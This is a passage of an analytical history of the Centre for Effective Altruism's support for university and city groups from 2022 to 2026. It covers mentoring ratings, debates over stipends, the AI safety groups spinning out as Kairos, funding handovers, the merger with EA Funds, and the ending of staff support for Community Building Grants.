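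### What the ratings measured

When asked in 2024 how likely they were to recommend the programme, OSP participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10. UGAP's seven pilot groups gave the same score in 2021, when the programme was longer and paid a stipend. Perhaps organisers valued the mentoring so much that they did not miss the rest. Students who sign up for free help may also nearly always rate it highly, in which case the score would be weak evidence of which version was better.

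Like CEA's earlier ratings, the score does not measure whether groups lasted, whether members changed career or gave more, or whether the organisers would have done as well without a mentor. CEA had also selected the applicants it thought most capable, so good results would not all be due to OSP. The team said in 2023 that the score was useful for measuring satisfaction and comparing programmes over time, but was not the best measure of impact. It had begun to record pledges, careers advice and jobs. Early data suggested that the pledges and advice calls alone might justify the cost, but it was hard to tell how many would have happened anyway. In 2024 the team devoted about a third of one full-time job to evaluation.

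The team's total cost was not public either, so donors could not calculate the cost of mentoring one organiser. Between August 2023 and June 2024 the team gave 52 groups a total of $122,077 for things like snacks, banners and books, less than the starting salaries of two American Campus Specialists. When a reader asked what the whole team cost, Pijpers answered that staff were probably the largest item. In December 2024 he apologised for not yet finding time to work out more.

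### Criticism after FTX

The day after FTX filed for bankruptcy, someone asked on the EA Forum how group leaders should respond. In December 2022, readers criticised CEA's annual review for calling 2022 "a year of continued growth" and saying little about FTX. One called the phrase a bit misleading and pointed out that a former CEA board member had committed an enormous financial fraud. Another was a little surprised that the list of what had gone badly left out FTX, and a third wanted a disclaimer at the top. Dalton replied that he was judging CEA's programmes, which had mostly gone well, and not effective altruism as a whole, but he agreed that he should have put a disclaimer about FTX at the start. One critic answered that after an event this large the usual measures matter less than strategy. That applies to UGAP, since the number of organisers CEA had mentored in 2022 could not show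 whether other students would still want to join their groups in 2023.

The most detailed criticism of university groups came from Banerjee (2023), a former president of the group at Columbia. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* argued that introductory fellowships led students to conclude that AI safety is the most important problem. In his account, the reading builds up to AI, enthusiastic facilitators argue with doubters, and the students who stay are mostly those who agree. He thought retreats made this worse. Newcomers spent days among people who talked confidently about subjects the newcomers knew nothing about, with no time to check the claims. He had come home from one retreat a firm believer in AI safety but unable to defend the view.

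He also objected to paying student organisers. Other student clubs rely on volunteers, most organisers he knew came from wealthy families, and the money had not made him take the role more seriously. He suggested paying only those who needed it, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

Banerjee acknowledged that he knew Columbia best. His main example from there is weaker than he made it sound. When he asked five students at the end of a fellowship to name the most pressing problem, two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He also suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, since the students who stay may already have held similar views. But he was describing his own mistakes as president, at one of the universities CEA had once prioritised, and others in the discussion recognised the social pressure he described.

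McCurdy replied that the team had been following these problems and that many others had noticed them too. The team's interviewers put counterarguments to applicants, and one of the most common reasons for rejecting a group was that its organisers agreed with effective altruism without understanding the arguments. She defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about what to do with their lives, but agreed that people need friends elsewhere who will challenge them. On pay, she pointed out that most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which made its own decisions. CEA had made its stipends opt-in and was considering ending them, which it largely did a few months later. She added that she had juggled part-time jobs as a student, and that being paid had let her spend the time on her group.

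Her reply was weakest on what happened inside the groups. The team could check an organiser's understanding before the semester, but it had no comparable way to check how that person then led discussions.

### A separate home for AI safety groups

MacAskill replied to Banerjee that AI safety had grown large enough to have its own movement, which would leave effective altruism freer to ask how to do the most good. McCurdy found many of his points compelling. By then, CEA was accepting a few AI safety student groups into OSP as a trial, and in February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to turn that support into an independent organisation.

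That spring, CEA advertised for a second co-founder, explaining that AI safety groups needed more specialised help than it was giving them. These groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups, and not everything had transferred well. CEA added that an independent organisation could also work with people who had no interest in effective altruism. It gave itself four months, but the plan depended on finding a funder by July. Neav Topaz joined Covarrubias, and the two left at the start of August to form Kairos. Kairos's first independent mentoring round accepted 35 people from 31 groups.

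CEA said the move would help it concentrate on "principles-first" groups, which teach a way of comparing problems and do not commit members to any one cause. This partly answers Banerjee's criticism, because a student who cared mainly about AI could now join a different group. But the split did not change how an effective altruism group presented AI to everyone else.

### Back to the top universities

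CEA had hoped in 2022 that someone else would advise the groups at top universities once CEA stopped doing so. No one did, and Open Philanthropy supplied only money. By the end of that year CEA was considering whether to offer retreats and advice again. In July 2024 it began a pilot with 15 organisers from groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. All ten had been focus universities in 2021.

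CEA wanted that, by June 2027, at least ten groups at top universities would each help eight or more highly engaged people per graduating class take significant action. This was almost the same target it had set for its Campus Centres in 2021. Each group was also meant to have at least 50 students a year complete an introductory fellowship, send 15 to 20 members to conferences, and write down how organisers would hand over to their successors.

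The methods were very different from those that had overwhelmed the Groups team in 2022. CEA gave organisers a version of OSP adapted to their group, with mentoring that began earlier and a retreat in August to plan the semester. It did not hire them, promise them two-year contracts or plan offices on campus. In its first year the pilot concentrated on basics such as fellowships and one-to-one conversations with keen members, and left experiments for later. The team already had a working programme for other universities, so the pilot was not its main work. This approach was cheaper and easier to abandon than the earlier one, but CEA was hoping for similar results from students with much less time and funding.

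The limited early evidence was encouraging. Most of the groups had more fellowship sign-ups than the year before, and almost all had at least 20. Organisers rated the support 9.6 in September. CEA advertised for a strategy lead to run the pilot and develop it further.

People had already questioned the focus on students and elite institutions in forum posts in 2022, and the choice of universities revived that complaint. CEA had not changed its mind about the talent at top universities, but it acknowledged that most talented and influential people study elsewhere, and that students elsewhere may be less likely to find effective altruism without a group. Speaking for himself, Pijpers added that he was sad that so few people had so much power to shape the world, but he thought it was worth trying to persuade them to use it well.

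The team was too small to add the pilot to its other work. In late 2024 CEA said that the team had fewer than three full-time staff and was dropping its winter retreat for organisers and its summer internship. CEA thought both were valuable but less useful than other ways of helping organisers run better groups. The 37 organisers at the January retreat had given it an average rating of 8.9, and more than 125 people had applied for that year's internship. The team kept OSP and planned to spend the time saved on grants, the pilot and hiring. It was also considering replacing the winter retreat with a summer one, so that groups could prepare before the academic year began.

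## Changes in funding and organisation, late 2024 to 2026

*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced on 10 December that Open Philanthropy, CEA's largest funder, would stop funding effective altruism groups at universities and pass that job to CEA, which was still looking for someone to run the pilot. These groups had until 31 December to apply to the University Organizer Fellowship one last time. Open Philanthropy expected most of the remaining grants to end with the academic year.

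Open Philanthropy was making grants in more areas than in 2022 and wanted to hand over its small-grants programmes where it could. Funding student groups well took a lot of staff time, and CEA already knew many of the organisers through its mentoring and retreats. Rose called Open Philanthropy "an okay home" for the programme but not an excellent one, and said that its opinion of student groups had not changed. CEA had given much the same explanation in April 2022, when it was overstretched and referred organisers who wanted a salary to Open Philanthropy. CEA was now taking the work back with a very small university team.

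The fellowship had covered group expenses, full-time organisers and part-time organisers. For expenses, CEA told groups to apply to its own Group Support Funding, which was less flexible because it set amounts for particular items. CEA had already taken over the salaries of full-time organisers that summer, but there were only two, although in 2021 it had hoped to have several full-time staff at each of a dozen universities by 2024. CEA had no application process for new full-time organisers and asked anyone interested to email.

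Nobody took over paying part-time organisers. CEA said it lacked the staff to run such a scheme and saw some of the same drawbacks that Open Philanthropy did. It said it would look into the question and hoped to publish its thinking by summer 2025.

### The dispute over stipends

Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organisers across all the kinds of group it funded, including AI safety groups. The usual rate had been $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. Rose described the decision as hard. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organisers said that stipends made them more motivated and effective and led them to work longer hours, and a few said they could not have organised without one. But organisers also said that other students tended to disapprove of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the money. Rose thought that students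 who were already explaining unusual ideas should not have to defend their pay as well.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that if stipends were a good use of money, dropping them to look frugal was wasteful. He added that organisers would then have to explain why a club about cost-effectiveness had ignored it. Another reader answered that paid organisers may do more work without being better value, and that stipends might put off newcomers, whom groups exist largely to attract. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much extra work the stipends produced, so it is hard to say who was right about value.

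The objection about poorer students came from an organiser who had set up a group alone with an Open Philanthropy grant. Without the grant, this organiser would probably have needed a job, and could not have worked while studying and running the group. Students with less money, higher living costs or fees to pay would find it harder still, so organising might become possible only for well-off students. One reader guessed that few organisers had applied because of hardship. Another pointed out that needing to earn money is normal for students, and cited surveys in which 56 percent of full-time undergraduates in Britain and 43 percent of full-time students in the United States had jobs.

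One commenter proposed keeping stipends only for students in financial need and capping them at ordinary campus wages. This seems better than keeping all the stipends or ending them all, since it would have cost less and been easier to defend on campus. The commenter also noted that organising helps people get jobs in effective altruism, so shutting out poorer students could affect who works in the field later.

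Pijpers, who led the university team, replied that the organiser was basically right and that some groups probably depended on stipends. He planned to ask current, former and potential organisers in the new year to find out how many. When someone asked whether students could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) in the meantime, he said he had not yet worked that out with EAIF and encouraged them to apply to Open Philanthropy before the deadline. In January 2025, CEA's list of funding sources included EAIF as a source of pay only for people running non-university groups.

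CEA seems never to have published the results of this research, but its later *Group Support Grants* says that the grants cannot pay for anyone's time or living expenses. The 2026 page for its mentoring programme, *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, says that there is no stipend and asks anyone whose ability to apply is affected to get in touch. CEA may learn about some of the students it is losing this way, but not about those who never look at the page.

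### AI safety groups go to Kairos

At first, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups because it saw no obvious organisation to take them over. In July 2025 it closed its university programme and handed most of these groups to Kairos, which had left CEA a year earlier. Open Philanthropy said that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give.

*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) described the replacement, which combined funding with mentoring. Each group received $500 to start with, then money for a budget its organisers had drafted with a mentor. Some graduate students could still be paid for their time.

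In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. That is about the size of OSP in 2024. Kairos also planned to pay regional organisers and start more groups at top universities, so AI safety groups may soon have more staff supporting them than effective altruism groups do.

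### One Groups team again

CEA had never fully separated its work with university groups from its work with city and national groups. By November 2024, McCurdy's page on CEA's website listed three subteams under her as Head of Groups, one each for university groups, city and national groups, and online courses. The two kinds of group work therefore had a single head again, but still had separate staff.

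The programmes merged during 2025. By November, CEA was offering OSP to city organisers as well as students. Isobella Taylor, who had run the student group in Manchester, led it. The University Groups Team's forum account had been renamed *CEA Groups Team*. CEA seems to have announced the merger no more formally than the split.

McCurdy was promoted to Director of Community Growth in 2025 and came to oversee the Groups, Online and Courses teams. That year the Groups team spent much of its time on CEA's wider plans for growth, which left less time for supporting groups. CEA still had no Head of Groups in early 2026, when it advertised for a *Program Manager, Global Groups*, who would report to McCurdy until that post was filled. Kennan McClung, who ran the pilot universities programme, became interim head and was Groups Lead by late November 2026. McCurdy left CEA in 2026.

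### The payout pause and the merger with EA Funds

On 9 May 2025, CEA's *Important announcement for groups* warned that CEA could not pay any grants in June or July. CEA legally belonged to the Effective Ventures charities, which were winding down, and it was preparing to become independent. Groups that needed money before August had two weeks to apply. CEA expected the pause to affect mainly universities where a semester began around that time, for example in Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa.

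EAIF also sometimes funded groups, but it was pausing too, and the last day to apply before the pause was 9 May. CEA therefore gave anyone hoping to use EAIF as a fallback less than a day's notice, although EA Funds had published its own warning four days earlier.

CEA resumed payments on 11 August, starting with university groups whose semesters began that month. It also closed a separate scheme for urgent grants, which had saved very little time, and encouraged more groups to apply for ordinary grants. The pause had been necessary because of CEA's planned independence from Effective Ventures, but this was delayed, and CEA was still part of Effective Ventures in February 2026.

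CEA completed its merger with EA Funds, EAIF's parent organisation, on 1 July 2025. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the leaders of the two organisations had explained that EA Funds moved large sums across borders with only two full-time employees and would probably be safer inside CEA. The two had been one project from 2017 to 2020.

The merger put nearly all the central funding for effective altruism groups in one organisation. CEA already made the small grants for expenses and ran Community Building Grants (CBG), which since 2022 had paid only city and national organisers. It now also ran EAIF, the main funding option for city groups outside CBG. Caleb and colleagues admitted that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money, and that they could not entirely rule out bias among grantmakers. In 2022, CEA had worried about the same kind of crowding out. University groups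 had less to lose from the merger, since EAIF was already turning most of them away. The leaders had not yet decided which part of the merged organisation would make grants to groups.

### What groups achieved in 2025

In February 2026 Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reported that participation in CEA's programmes had grown by 20 to 25 percent in a year at every level of engagement. Of the roughly 58,000 people CEA counted at the first level, only about 2,100 had come to a group's introductory event, while about 40,000 had looked at three or more pages of a website. The overall growth is therefore weak evidence about groups, and CEA's separate figures for them are more useful.

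| | Pilot universities, 2024 | Pilot universities, 2025 | Other supported groups, 2024 | Other supported groups, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | 205 | 638 | about 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| People who finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | about 200 | about 275 |

The pilot groups clearly grew, but probably by less than the table suggests. The pilot began in July 2024, so the first column may cover only half a year. CEA also overstated three of the six increases, apparently by giving the 2025 number as a percentage of the 2024 one. It reported growth of 209 percent in fellowship graduates and 233 percent in highly engaged members at the pilot universities, when the increases were about 108 and 133 percent. For highly engaged members at the other groups, it reported 135 percent when the increase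 was about 38 percent. The pilot was still well short of its target of 50 fellowship graduates a year at each university, with an average of about 24 if it still had ten groups.

At the other groups, attendance at introductory events rose by half, but the number of people finishing a fellowship rose by only about 8 percent. These groups seem to have got better at attracting students to a first meeting but not much better at keeping them for eight weeks.

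Zach and Oscar also reported that CEA had revived several groups at pilot universities, including Stanford's, but they did not say how large the Stanford group now was. That group had previously become inactive in 2016 and had recovered by 2020 under an organiser CEA was paying. Although the group was then strong and had a full-time organiser, it evidently did not stay active after the people involved moved on.

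OSP reached 223 organisers from 50 countries in 2025, up from 189 in 2024. Some of the increase may have come from city groups. The 2025 organisers gave the programme an average rating of 8.9 out of 10. When CEA advertised for someone to run its global support, it acknowledged that it was not clear that groups were reaching their potential, and that it had not yet perfected a way of supporting volunteers on a large scale.

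### Community Building Grants in 2026

On 26 March 2026, CEA announced in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* that EA Funds would take over evaluating CBG grants to city and national groups later that year, and that most staff support for grantees was ending.

CBG had 11 grantees by then: groups covering Australia, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New York and Washington, and AI Safety India. Their funding would continue, and CEA did not expect to raise its standard for grants. It had moved all 2026 evaluations to the start of the year so that the handover would not interrupt anyone's pay. The money from Coefficient Giving would stay separate from EAIF's, though the future head of EAIF would probably manage both. CBG would remain closed to new applicants.

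CEA stopped holding regular check-ins with grantees and writing new guides for them. The grantees took over running their group calls and Slack workspace. CEA ended the grantees' retreat in its existing form, though people outside CEA were planning a broader event to replace it. Groups could still use CEA's general resources and ask its Community Health team for help with problems.

CEA said that CBG could not grow in the way CEA's strategy required. It compared the programme with EAGx, its series of locally organised conferences, which had spread because organisers could follow a standard model. CEA had looked into writing a similar model for city and national groups, but the best groups worked in different ways and their success depended heavily on who led them. It also believed that the large majority of CBG's impact came from the money, and that it could therefore stop its other support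 and keep most of the benefit.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Eleven groups with different programmes are hard to copy, and CEA had been trying to work out what full-time organising should look like since 2021. The second half is weaker, because if a group depends on its leader, anything that helps to find and keep good leaders matters a lot. CEA expected that ending the support would make it harder to recruit and keep them, though it did not know by how much. It did not publish the evidence that most of the impact came from grants. CBG recipients had become more satisfied when Gledhill was calling them regularly, which at least suggests they valued the contact.

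CEA conceded other drawbacks. Some grantees had asked for more guidance and would now get less. Grantees might lose touch with one another, and they would know less about how their funder made decisions, which could leave good ideas unfunded. CEA acknowledged that surprising decisions had already frustrated some groups.

One commenter wondered whether CEA was favouring what it could measure. The most successful group leaders the commenter knew encouraged their members and held them to their commitments, although this takes too much time to do for many people. The commenter expected groups to get worse and grow more slowly without such support, but could not call the decision wrong without knowing what the staff would do instead.

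This argument has some merit. CEA had spent the previous year building a system to count people at each level of engagement, and that system does not record a call that stops a good organiser from quitting. But CEA was also giving close support to the pilot universities, and Zach and Oscar said they had prioritised that work even though it added few people to the headline numbers. So a simple bias towards what is easy to count does not explain the decision very well. CEA seems to have been more willing to spend staff time on a few groups at top universities than on a few city and national groups. That may be the right choice, but in the announcement CEA defended it as a question of scale and did not compare the two kinds of group.

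### The position in December 2026

The handover to EA Funds was slow. CEA had begun recruiting a head for EAIF in April. The advertisement, *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund*, said the new head would also oversee an updated version of CBG. In September, the EA Forum's entry on the programme still described the transfer as under way. On 28 November, CEA's *Meet the team* page listed no head of EAIF.

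The same page listed four people under Groups. McClung led both the team and the pilot universities programme, and James Lester worked on the pilot with him. Taylor ran OSP. Pijpers, now chief of staff for Community Growth, split his time between Groups and other teams. None of the four was listed as responsible for professional city and national groups, and nobody had the title of Program Manager, Global Groups, although CEA had wanted someone to start in that role in May.

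OSP was open to university, city and national groups, and CEA expected about 70 percent of organisers in the autumn 2026 round to keep their mentor for the whole semester, according to *Apply to mentor EA groups*.

CEA also planned to combine Groups with Events, Online and Courses in a single Community Growth Team. The August advertisement for McCurdy's successor, *Director of Community Growth*, said CEA was on track to raise more than $100 million that year, so money was unlikely to limit the team. Applications closed on 14 September, but at the end of November CEA's staff page did not yet list a new director.
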